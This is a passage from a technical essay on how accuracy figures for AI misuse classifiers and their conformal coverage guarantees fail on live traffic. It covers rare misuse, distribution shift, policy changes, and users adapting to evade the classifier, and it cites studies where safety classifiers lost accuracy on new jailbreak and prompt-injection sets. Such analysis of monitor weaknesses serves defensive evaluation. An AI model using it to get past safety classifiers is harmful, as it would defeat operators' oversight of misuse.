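Compared with never flagging, each correct flag removes an error and each false flag adds one. A classifier is therefore more accurate than one that never flags only if more than half of its flags are right. At a prevalence of 0.1%, never flagging is 99.9% accurate, so a classifier needs an accuracy above 99.9% for most of its flags to be right. At 95% accuracy, its precision is below 2%, whatever the recall. Even if it flagged all 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, its 50,000 errors would all be false flags, and its precision would be 1,000 / 51,000. An operator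 who tuned the cutoff to maximize live accuracy would raise it until few flags were left.

Prevalence in live traffic can be lower than 0.1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are forms of distress, not misuse, and OpenAI warns that at such low rates small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly. At 0.01%, the classifier in the table would have a precision of about 0.2%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

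### Prevalence in published test results

F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, has the same problem as precision. For the classifier in the table, it is 0.92 on the benchmark and 0.03 on live traffic. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) leave F1 out of their results in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* for this reason. A benchmark for studying misuse has to contain a much higher proportion of misuse than any real deployment, so its precision and F1 depend partly on the proportion its makers chose. They instead report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and argue that this is closer to how operators choose a cutoff in practice, since operators can accept only as many false alarms as their reviewers can handle.

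Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows the effect on a commercial detector, Tuteliq Detect. The machine-learning company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study, which used synthetic messages in six categories, including romance scams, bullying and gambling harm. About half of the messages were harmful. On the English messages, accuracy ranged from 92.3% to 96.2% across the categories, and precision from 95.7% to 100%. Tuzhykov then calculated a cautious estimate of precision for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, using the low end of the confidence interval for recall and the high end for the false-positive rate. The estimated precision ranged from 8% to 20%.

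In three of the categories, the detector flagged no harmless English messages, so the best single estimate of its precision is 100% at any prevalence. But each category had only about 115 such messages, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3%, and at that rate roughly four flags in five would be wrong. A test can thus be large enough to estimate accuracy to within a few points and still leave precision on live traffic almost unknown. The true false-positive rate may well be lower than these limits, because Tuzhykov made most of the harmless messages resemble harmful ones. The detector flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the full set, which also included Ukrainian and mixed-language text.

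Anthropic has published similar figures for a classifier that separates concerning from benign conversations about nuclear technology. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives its accuracy as 96% in preliminary testing. According to *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, it correctly classified all of the benign synthetic exchanges and almost 95% of the concerning ones. If these figures describe the same test, the formula for β becomes 0.04 = π × 0.05, so roughly 80% of the test exchanges were concerning. The share in Claude's traffic can't be anywhere near that high. If the classifier raised no false flags on that traffic, its accuracy there would be close to 100%, but this conclusion depends entirely on the false-positive rate, which the test could only show to be small, and not on the 96%. Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic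 and reports that it works well there too.

### Whether rarer misuse lowers accuracy

The table assumed that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the classifier moves from the benchmark to live traffic. That is true under pure label shift, where prevalence changes but harmful items and harmless items each look as they did before. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, point out that the whole distribution of scores within each class then stays the same as well. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to accuracy:

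β = (false-positive rate) + π × (miss rate − false-positive rate)

As misuse gets rarer, β moves linearly toward the false-positive rate, so accuracy falls only if the false-positive rate is higher than the miss rate (1 − recall). In the table, the false-positive rate was 5% and the miss rate was 10%, so accuracy rose. If the two rates are swapped, recall is 95%, the false-positive rate is 10%, and benchmark accuracy is still 92.5%. On live traffic, however, accuracy drops to 90.0% and precision drops to 0.9%.

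An operator who knows both the miss rate and the false-positive rate can use the larger one as β, which will be valid at any prevalence under pure label shift. The classifier from the first example has a miss rate of 6% and a false-positive rate of 4%, so its live error rate is at most 6%, and about 4% if misuse is very rare.

An accuracy figure alone supports a much weaker guarantee. If half of a benchmark is harmless and the classifier is wrong about 5% of all the items, those errors could all be false flags, which would make the false-positive rate 10%. So 95% accuracy on that benchmark guarantees only about 90% accuracy on traffic with little misuse, even if only the prevalence of misuse has changed. With α = 0.05, the theorem's floor drops from 90% to 85%. At the same accuracy, a larger harmful share allows a higher false-positive rate, up to 25% if 80% of the items are harmful.

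### What average coverage implies for harmful items and for flags

Someone who reads "coverage of at least 90%" next to a misuse flag will probably want to know either how much of the misuse the system catches or how often a flag is right. Average coverage puts a lower limit on both, and each limit can be derived in one line.

Start with the harmful items. The sets miss the true label on at most α + β of all traffic. In the worst case, every one of those misses falls on a harmful item. Harmful items make up π of the traffic, so at most (α + β) / π of them have a set that misses, and

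coverage among harmful items ≥ 1 − (α + β) / π

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the same arithmetic for small groups of patients.

For flags, the relevant errors are the sets that read {harmful} on a harmless item. These too can't exceed α + β of all traffic, so

share of flags that are right ≥ 1 − (α + β) / (share flagged)

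"Share flagged" is the share of items whose set is {harmful}, so it excludes any flag that the method has turned into an empty set. An operator can measure this share on unlabeled traffic but cannot know π without labels.

Here are the two floors for the classifier in the table. A dash means the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

| | Benchmark, 50% harmful | Live traffic, 0.1% harmful |
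|---|---|---|
| Actual recall of the plain verdict | 90% | 90% |
| Floor for harmful items, plain verdict | 85% | – |
| Floor for harmful items, method with α = 0.05 | 75% | – |
| Actual precision of the plain verdict | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| Floor for flags, plain verdict | 84% | 1.6% |
| Floor for flags, method with α = 0.05 | at most 74% | – |

The floors on the share of flags that are correct are loose on the benchmark but would be useful. On live traffic, only one floor is above zero, and it guarantees that at least 1.6% of flags are correct.

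A more accurate classifier doesn't easily solve this problem. The guaranteed coverage for harmful items is above zero only if α + β is smaller than π, which at a prevalence of 0.1% requires an accuracy above 99.9%. To guarantee that the sets cover 90% of the misuse, α + β would have to be 0.01% or less. Barber and colleagues note that a method can protect small groups by aiming for a much stricter overall target, such as 99.5% instead of 95% for groups that make up a tenth of the population, but this makes the predictions very wide. An operator who calibrates on predicted labels can't use this method, because lowering α doesn't reduce β.

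All of the misuse can fall within the fraction α of conversations that the guarantee allows the prediction sets to miss. With α = 0.05, about 50,000 of a million conversations get an empty set, and nothing in the theorem prevents the 1,000 harmful ones from being among them. This is quite plausible if the classifier has high confidence on ordinary conversations and low confidence on misuse. If reviewers read every conversation with an empty set, this would be an excellent outcome, even though 98% of what they read would be harmless. If the system treats an empty set as "no flag", it catches no misuse, and its coverage is still above the guaranteed minimum.

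Such gaps also occur in practice. Han and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on labeled data from one source and tested them on another, with a coverage target of 90%. When a classifier for 65 kinds of object was calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs, average coverage was 98.1%, but coverage for the worst class was 19.2%. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest coverage to 86.4%, but also increased the average prediction set from 1.6 labels to 3.3. Separate thresholds didn't help when a model for recognizing human actions was tested on a different dataset. With or without them, average coverage was about 50% and coverage for the worst class was zero.

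Coverage among harmful items is also an average. Across all languages in Tuzhykov's test, the detector flagged 95.1% of the 814 harmful messages written by perpetrators, but only 63.6% of the 107 third-party reports of ongoing harm, such as a friend describing someone's bullying. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the settings that the product offers for reports of harm. Recall over all the harmful messages was 91%. On a platform where most harmful items were third-party reports, the same detector could have a recall below 80% even if its performance on each kind of message stayed the same.

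## Which changes in traffic break the guarantee

Accuracy, like recall, depends on the mix of items a classifier receives. The β in the theorem has to be the error rate on live traffic, which can differ from the error rate on a benchmark.

Flechsig and Pilz rule out this difference by assuming that every item-label pair, including those in the classifier's training data, is drawn independently from one distribution. Their height-and-weight example satisfied this assumption because they split a single dataset at random and estimated the accuracy on one part. They warn that users can only estimate a classifier's accuracy, and they leave versions of the theorem for changing data to future work.

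### What the operator can and cannot see

The α and β in 1 − α − β come from separate steps of the proof. α bounds how often the classifier's own label scores above the threshold. This depends only on the incoming conversation, the classifier and the threshold, all of which the operator has. If the operator calibrates on a random sample of recent live traffic, the α bound holds for traffic from the same period, however unusual the benchmark was.

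The operator can check whether traffic has changed since calibration, because the share of empty sets should stay close to α if it hasn't. Suppose the operator calibrated on 100,000 conversations with α = 0.05 and later finds 70,000 empty sets among one day's million conversations, when about 50,000 were expected. Chance can't explain the difference, so the traffic must have changed. An operator who recalibrates every morning loses this signal, because each new threshold brings the share back to 5%. Running an old threshold alongside the new one preserves the signal.

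β limits how often the true label scores worse than the predicted one, and nobody can observe that without true labels. The share of empty sets is no help, because a classifier that is confidently wrong about a conversation doesn't return an empty set. The operator therefore has to use a figure from somewhere else, usually a benchmark.

On live traffic, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − (live error rate). An operator who uses the benchmark figure claims 1 − α − (benchmark error rate). That claim follows from the theorem if the live error rate is no higher than the benchmark error rate. If the live error rate is higher, the theorem no longer guarantees the claim, though the claim may still be true, for example because many of the errors fall on conversations that also have empty sets.

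The benchmark's error rate is itself an estimate. With 1,000 items and 50 errors, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

### How far a benchmark error rate carries over

Two simple inequalities limit how much worse the live error rate can be. One uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distributions here are those of a conversation together with its true label, on the benchmark and in live traffic. "The verdict is wrong" is one such event, so

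live error rate ≤ benchmark error rate + total variation distance

The other inequality uses a ratio. If no kind of labeled item is more than κ times as common in live traffic as on the benchmark, then the items that the classifier gets wrong can't be more than κ times as common either, so

live error rate ≤ κ × benchmark error rate

Either bound can be much better than the other. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) contains an example in which one group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common and everything else about 0.99 times as common. According to the paper, scaling any bound by the largest ratio then has the same effect as making the calibration set 21 times smaller. Yet these ratios imply that the group makes up only about 1% of the new data, so very little has changed overall. The table compares the bounds for this and three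 other changes, all with a benchmark error rate of 5%. A dash means the bound is above 100%.

| Change from benchmark to live traffic | Distance | κ | Live error at most (distance) | Live error at most (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare group becomes 21 times as common | 1% | 21 | 6% | – |
| Harmful share falls from 50% to 0.1%, with no other change | 49.9% | 2 | 54.9% | 10% |
| A tenth of traffic is of a kind the benchmark lacks | 10% | infinite | 15% | – |
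| Nine tenths of traffic is of kinds the benchmark lacks | 90% | infinite | 95% | – |

Take the case where a tenth of the traffic is new, for example because the service has just opened to speakers of a language that the benchmark doesn't include. Suppose the other nine tenths look exactly like the benchmark. At worst, the classifier is wrong about every conversation in the new language, and the live error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. With α = 0.05, the floor on coverage is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.145 = 80.5%, although the operator claimed 90%. (The distance bound gives 80%. It is slightly looser because it allows for the possibility that the part of the benchmark missing from live traffic contained no errors.)

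The classifier may do much better than this. If it were wrong about only 20% of the new conversations, the live error rate would be 6.5% and the floor would be 88.5%. But the operator needs labeled conversations in the new language to find out.

Each further percentage point of unfamiliar traffic lowers the worst-case floor by 0.95 points, so the floor is 4.5% when 90% of traffic is unfamiliar. A misuse benchmark can easily lack this much of live traffic, because benchmark makers tend to collect clearly harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious, while most people ask an AI system for help with code, emails or homework. κ is infinite if live traffic includes anything the benchmark lacks.

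An operator can show that the distance is large by training a model to tell benchmark conversations from live ones and testing it on an equal number of each. If the model is right with frequency a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 95% accuracy means the distance is at least 90%. If the model can't tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because another model might succeed and because the distance also covers the live labels, which the model isn't given.

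The classifier may do no worse on live traffic even when the distance is large, since ordinary conversations may well be easier than benchmark ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show that conformal coverage depends on how much the nonconformity scores change, which can be far less than the change in the items. If live conversations are longer but the classifier's scores don't depend on length, the extra length doesn't reduce coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds that are generally tighter still, using the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. In one of its examples, the total variation bounds can't establish 90% coverage for any choice of α, but the newer bounds can.

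Both refinements compare the scores of true labels, so they can't be computed on unlabeled live traffic. The most extreme refinement would record only whether the verdict on each item was right. The total variation distance would then equal the difference between the two error rates, which is what the operator was trying to find out.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, some kinds of input become more common and others less, but the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier might be wrong about 2% of short chats and 20% of long role-play stories. If one benchmark conversation in six is a story, the benchmark error rate is 5%. If stories grow to half of live traffic, the live error rate is 11%, even though the error rate on each kind of conversation hasn't changed. If only one live conversation in 20 is a story, the live error rate is 2.9%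 and the benchmark claim still holds. Recalibrating on live traffic keeps the α part valid in both cases, so only the β part can fail.

Real prompts change a great deal. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, a similarity score that is near 1 for sets that are alike and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, prompts from different groups of users 0.61, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05. In a small sample that they read manually, later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more detailed instructions. A benchmark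 that resembled a service's traffic at launch could therefore match it poorly a year later, or in another country.

These scores don't translate into error rates. Seegmiller and Preum also trained chat models on prompts from one source, tested them on prompts from another, and compared their replies with those of models trained on prompts from the test source. The mismatched models lost about 44% of the comparisons across time and 87% across user groups, even though the user groups' prompts differed less by MAUVE. Part of the gap probably comes from the design, since both models in a comparison across time had trained on prompts from the same early months. The experiment also tested how well models write replies, not how well they flag misuse. Still, the result is a reason not to guess how much a model's performance has changed from how much its inputs have.

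### When misuse becomes more or less common

Label shift changes only the prevalence of misuse. For instance, scam requests might rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic before a holiday while still looking much like earlier scams. For the classifier with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate, this would raise the error rate only from 5.005% to 5.05%. As explained above, the much larger shift from a half-harmful benchmark to live traffic breaks the benchmark claim only if the false-positive rate is higher than the miss rate.

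The scams barely affect the α part. They replace only 0.9% of the traffic, so the share of empty sets can change by at most 0.9 percentage points, and recalibration removes even that change.

If the policy gives every conversation one definite label, the wave of scams is also a covariate shift, because only the mix of conversations has changed. Label shift is a stronger assumption because it requires the mix within both the harmful and the harmless conversations to stay the same. When it holds, a single number, π, describes the whole change. A new type of scam would violate the assumption even if the total number of scams stayed the same.

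### When the policy changes

In concept shift, the correct label for the same conversation changes. Suppose an operator used to allow requests for help with gambling strategies but now bans them, and 3% of conversations are such requests. The correct label for those conversations changes from harmless to harmful, but a classifier trained on the old policy still passes them, so its error rate could rise from 5% to as much as 8%.

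Nothing in the inputs reveals this. The conversations are the same as the day before, the scores are the same, and the share of empty sets stays at 5%. The α part is still valid, and the β part has failed without any visible sign. (A classifier that reads the policy as part of its input is different. Its scores may change along with the policy, so the operator has to recalibrate as well.)

The same problem can exist from the first day if the benchmark's annotators applied a different policy from the operator's. The true error rate can exceed the measured one by as much as the share of labels the operator would dispute. Suppose that share is 7%, roughly the rate at which Sandoval and Topcu's LLM judge disagreed with human annotators. If the measured error rate is 5%, the true rate could then be as high as 12%. With α = 0.05, the lower bound on coverage would drop from 90% to 83%, even if live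 traffic looked exactly like the benchmark.

After a policy change, the operator can relabel the old benchmark under the current policy and measure the error rate again, without any live labels. This corrects only the labels, so the benchmark may still contain few conversations of the kind a new rule concerns.

### When traffic drifts after calibration

Traffic can also change after the operator sets the threshold. An operator might calibrate in August and see many more homework questions in September. If the classifier assigns lower confidence to these questions than to August's conversations, more than 5% of the sets will be empty, and the α part of the guarantee fails.

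In this case, the operator can measure the problem by counting empty sets. If 8% of sets are now empty, the coverage floor is 1 − 0.08 − β, with the observed share replacing α. Recalibrating brings the share of empty sets back to 5%. β may have changed too, but the count of empty sets doesn't show whether it has. Updating the classifier has a similar effect, because the operator must set a new threshold for the new scores and rerun the benchmark for the new verdicts.

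Barber and colleagues give an example of such drift from Australian electricity data. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch because the relationships in the data had changed since calibration. The researchers, unlike the operator of a misuse classifier, later learned the true values, so they could measure the drop in coverage directly.

### When users adapt to the classifier

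Some people whose requests get blocked will change how they ask, and those who get past the classifier will continue. The misuse that remains in the traffic is then increasingly the kind the classifier misses. This breaks the label shift assumption that harmful conversations keep looking the same. It also undermines exchangeability, because later conversations depend on earlier verdicts.

Even if every harmful user learns to evade the classifier, both parts of the guarantee can hold almost unchanged because misuse is so rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the error rate and the share of empty sets can each rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a guarantee for harmful conversations alone would fail completely.

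Ordinary users may also adapt, for example by avoiding wording that has triggered false flags, which would lower the error rate. Because they send nearly all the traffic, their behavior affects average coverage far more than the behavior of people attempting misuse does.

### Reweighting the benchmark

Conformal methods exist for several of these changes, but each requires knowing something about how live traffic relates to the benchmark. Even unlimited unlabeled traffic can't replace that knowledge, as Han and colleagues prove for class-conditional coverage. Most methods also start from labeled calibration data, so an operator with a labeled benchmark would use its true labels instead of the classifier's predictions.

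*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard correction for covariate shift. It works like split conformal prediction, but weights each calibration item by its density ratio, which is the frequency of that kind of input in live traffic divided by its frequency on the benchmark. If stories are 10% of the benchmark and 50% of live traffic, each benchmark story gets a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of about 0.56. The threshold is then the weighted quantile of the scores. With the correct weights, coverage is at least 1 − α, with no β to subtract.

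The method also reserves some weight for an infinitely high score, in proportion to the new item's density ratio. With 1,000 benchmark items and α = 0.05, a conversation therefore gets both labels if its kind is more than about 53 times as common in live traffic as on the benchmark. If the benchmark contains few ordinary conversations, much of the traffic would get this inconclusive result.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of NASA airfoil noise, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test items without a shift and 82.2% after they deliberately changed the mix of test inputs. Weighting by the true density ratios restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabeled data gave 91.0%. To estimate the weights, they trained a model to distinguish the original inputs from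 the shifted ones, then converted its probability p that an item came from the shifted set into a weight of p / (1 − p).

Uneven weights reduce the information in the calibration data. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example with the stories, 1,000 benchmark items have an effective sample size of only about 360.

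The repair depends on three conditions. Each kind of input must have the same correct label on the benchmark and in live traffic, so the repair can't be used if the two follow different policies. Every kind of live input must occur on the benchmark, because no finite weight can make up for a missing kind. The density ratios must also be known or well estimated. In the airfoil experiment, one of the models sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an item came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. Capping avoids the numerical problem, but on live traffic it could also hide that the benchmark has nothing like the item.

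The ratios are much harder to estimate for text than for five variables. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to estimate them from raw prompts. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and estimate the ratios from the embeddings. They also replace the new item's weight with the largest weight in the calibration data, so that unusual prompts don't automatically get every label.

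One experiment compared ordinary conformal prediction with a new method on multiple-choice exam questions with six possible answers, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. It covered 272 pairs of subjects and 16 language models. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and for several models it missed the target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets, but coverage on some pairs was still below 90%.

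Lin and colleagues guarantee coverage of 1 − α minus a gap that depends on how much the true labels' scores differ between the benchmark and live traffic. The gap is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores. This may not hold for misuse. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about the same drug in nearly the same words, and an embedding that mainly captures the topic would place their prompts close together. Reweighting has also failed in experiments on safety classifiers, described below.

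The problem is easier when traffic changes only in its proportions of known groups, such as chats, stories and code. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a model to recognize the group an item belongs to, and use its estimates to weight each group's calibration scores. The model can be wrong about some items, and in one version of the method its estimated proportions only have to be right on average over the traffic. In tests on 100 different mixtures of photographs from 26 groups, the method kept coverage at the 95% target, while ordinary conformal prediction missed it for some mixtures.

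Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to misuse detection. They set a threshold for detecting a language model's false answers, using only false answers as calibration data so that the threshold controlled recall instead of average coverage. With an ordinary threshold, recall varied widely as the mix of trivia and mathematics in the test questions changed. It stayed much closer to the target when they gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the test question. No proof supports this variant, and it still needs calibration data containing questions like the new ones. An operator could try the same method with labeled harmful conversations, but a new kind of misuse would have no close match among them.

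### Correcting for prevalence

Correcting for label shift requires far fewer weights. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) weight each calibration item by the frequency of its true label in the new data divided by that label's frequency in the calibration data. A misuse flag has two labels, so it needs only two weights. If half of the benchmark and 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, harmful items get a weight of 0.002 and harmless ones 1.998. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large datasets and under technical conditions.

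The operator can estimate prevalence from the share of live conversations that the classifier flags:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a flagged share of 5.085% gives an estimated misuse share of π = 0.1%. When misuse is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate measured on the benchmark had been 4.9%, the same flagged share would have given an estimate of 0.22%, and at 5.1% the estimate would have been negative.

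Whether π is 0.1% or 0.2% hardly matters for average coverage. The weight of harmless items is 1.998 in the first case and 1.996 in the second, and the threshold is almost the same because harmless items determine nearly all of it. The correction restores average coverage on live traffic but does almost nothing to control coverage among harmful conversations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also recommend considering the per-class thresholds described earlier, which can be set without estimating prevalence. With these thresholds, coverage within each class holds at any prevalence under pure label shift, and so does average coverage.

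The formula for π can also show that the label-shift assumption is false. Suppose the benchmark's false-positive rate is 5% but the classifier flags only 2% of live traffic. Pure label shift can't explain this, because the classifier would flag 5% of conversations even if none were misuse. The harmless conversations in live traffic must therefore differ from the benchmark's, and they are probably easier to classify. This could well happen if the benchmark's makers chose harmless items that resemble misuse. The live error rate may then be lower than the benchmark's, but the 2% flag rate doesn't prove it, because the classifier could also be missing more misuse.

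### Allowing for unknown change

Barber and colleagues don't assume any particular kind of change. Their method gives each calibration item a weight that the user fixes in advance, usually a higher one for more recent items. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is item i's share of the total weight and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if item i and the new item trade places. If the items are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns. For independent items, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions that the two items came from.

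Suppose this distance grows by at most 0.1 percentage points for each day between two items. If an operator weights a full year of calibration data equally, the average item is about 183 days old, and the formula allows a coverage loss of up to 37 points. If each day's data instead counts for 10% less than the next day's, the weighted average age is 10 days and the loss is at most 2 points. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, but that matters little when unlabeled traffic is plentiful.

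Applying this to the scores of predicted labels protects the α part against drift without any true labels, but it doesn't help with β. It also doesn't help an operator who calibrates on a labeled benchmark, because the benchmark items usually come from one source and are all about equally far from today's traffic. Weighting some items more than others then achieves little, and lowering all the weights together only makes the prediction sets larger, until every conversation gets both labels.

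The inequality holds for any data, but Barber and colleagues acknowledge that it is meaningless if the distances are large. Lin and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the distances between true-label scores without labels from the new data. Anyone using the method has to assume that recent items are a good guide to the next one. That is often reasonable for ordinary use from one week to the next, but much less so just after a product launch or a new cutoff that some users are already trying to get around.

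## How far accuracy falls outside the benchmark

Researchers have mostly studied this question by taking a classifier that scored well on one set of prompts and testing it on another. The error rates they report can be used as β in the floor on coverage, 1 − α − β. All the examples below use α = 0.05, so the floor is the accuracy minus 5 percentage points.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an AI agent will read, such as an email). The classifier was a linear probe, a simple model that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The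 main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also trained the probe on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't involve a cutoff, so it can't replace 1 − β. If every malicious prompt scored 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing. In Fomin's experiment, accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 averaged 81.8% over the left-out datasets, so β was 18.2% and the floor was 76.8%. Using the AUC of 0.912 as 1 − β would have given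 a floor of 86.2%.

Six of the datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Claimed floor | Floor when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 89.5% | 64.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
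| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 94.2% | 77.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 72.7% |

The gaps are approximate because the two accuracy columns are based on different samples from each dataset, and the first deepset figure is based on only 116 prompts.

In the first four rows, accuracy on the left-out dataset is below the claimed coverage floor. Coverage can't exceed accuracy when a two-label classifier calibrates on its own predictions with a cutoff of 0.5. If an operator's traffic had looked like one of those four datasets, the coverage claim would have been false, not just unproven.

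The datasets that contain only harmless prompts are the most relevant to average coverage on live traffic, where misuse is rare. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection that includes general-knowledge questions, but 17.4% of the Enron emails. The rates for the other three were 2.0%, 4.9% and 7.6%. On traffic with almost no misuse, the floor could therefore range from about 78% to 95%, depending on the kind of harmless text people send.

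Recall varied even more. The probe caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 98.9% of InjecAgent, both of which contain only malicious examples. When Fomin built the probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, recall on InjecAgent was 0%.

### How a dataset's style inflates a score

Suppose a benchmark takes all its harmless items from a company's email archive and all its harmful ones from a collection of role-play jailbreaks. A classifier could get a perfect score by learning that emails are harmless and role-play is harmful. It would pass an email with malicious instructions and flag innocent fiction, but test items from the same two sources can't reveal these errors.

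Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's leave-one-out tests (two of the original 18 were merged) contain only one class, so recognizing one of those datasets is enough to get the label right. A simple classifier correctly identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time from one processed version of the activations and 89.1% of the time from the raw activations, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

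Such shortcuts may cause only part of the drop, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause all of it. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the processed activations, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was left out of training. Removing those 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, didn't close it.

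In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) report a cleaner example from building a benchmark for 33 misuse classifiers. A small Mistral model had a suspiciously high detection rate of about 97%. Another Mistral model had written some of the harmful test prompts, so they had a third model, from outside the test, rephrase those prompts. The small model's detection rate dropped to 94%, while no other classifier's score changed much. The small model had apparently been detecting the other Mistral model's writing style. An operator who took β from the first version of the benchmark would have set the floor about three points too high for harmful prompts from other sources.

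### New attacks on ready-made classifiers

Operators often use classifiers that others trained, and may not know which public prompts were in the training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Its floor would have fallen from 86.0% to 28.8%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young describes as the best at generalizing, lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

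The two sets differ in class balance as well as novelty. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful and only 10 are harmless, while Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless. A classifier that rarely flags anything will score much worse on the new set even if its accuracy on each class is the same in both.

Young also reports each classifier's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. Because only 10 of the new prompts are harmless, these figures narrow recall on each set to a small range:

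| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's accuracy collapsed because its recall fell from about nine in ten harmful prompts in the public set to only about one in three in the new set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy with little or no change in recall. It was already missing nearly four in five harmful prompts, and the new set contains few harmless prompts to offset those errors. Most of Granite-Guardian's small loss also comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

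Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind, as many present a harmful request as research or ordinary business. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.89), but another operator's policy might well treat that message as harmless. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

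Newness alone can't explain the drop, because Waibl and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard-8B on a partly new set, and it did very well. They wrote or generated most of the harmful prompts and took the rest from existing datasets. The classifier caught 94.9% of the 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96% and a floor of 91%. The researchers had excluded borderline cases and ran the classifier in a strict mode that counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. A plainly worded request is probably easy to recognize even if nobody has published it.

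### Classifiers tested on the wrong task

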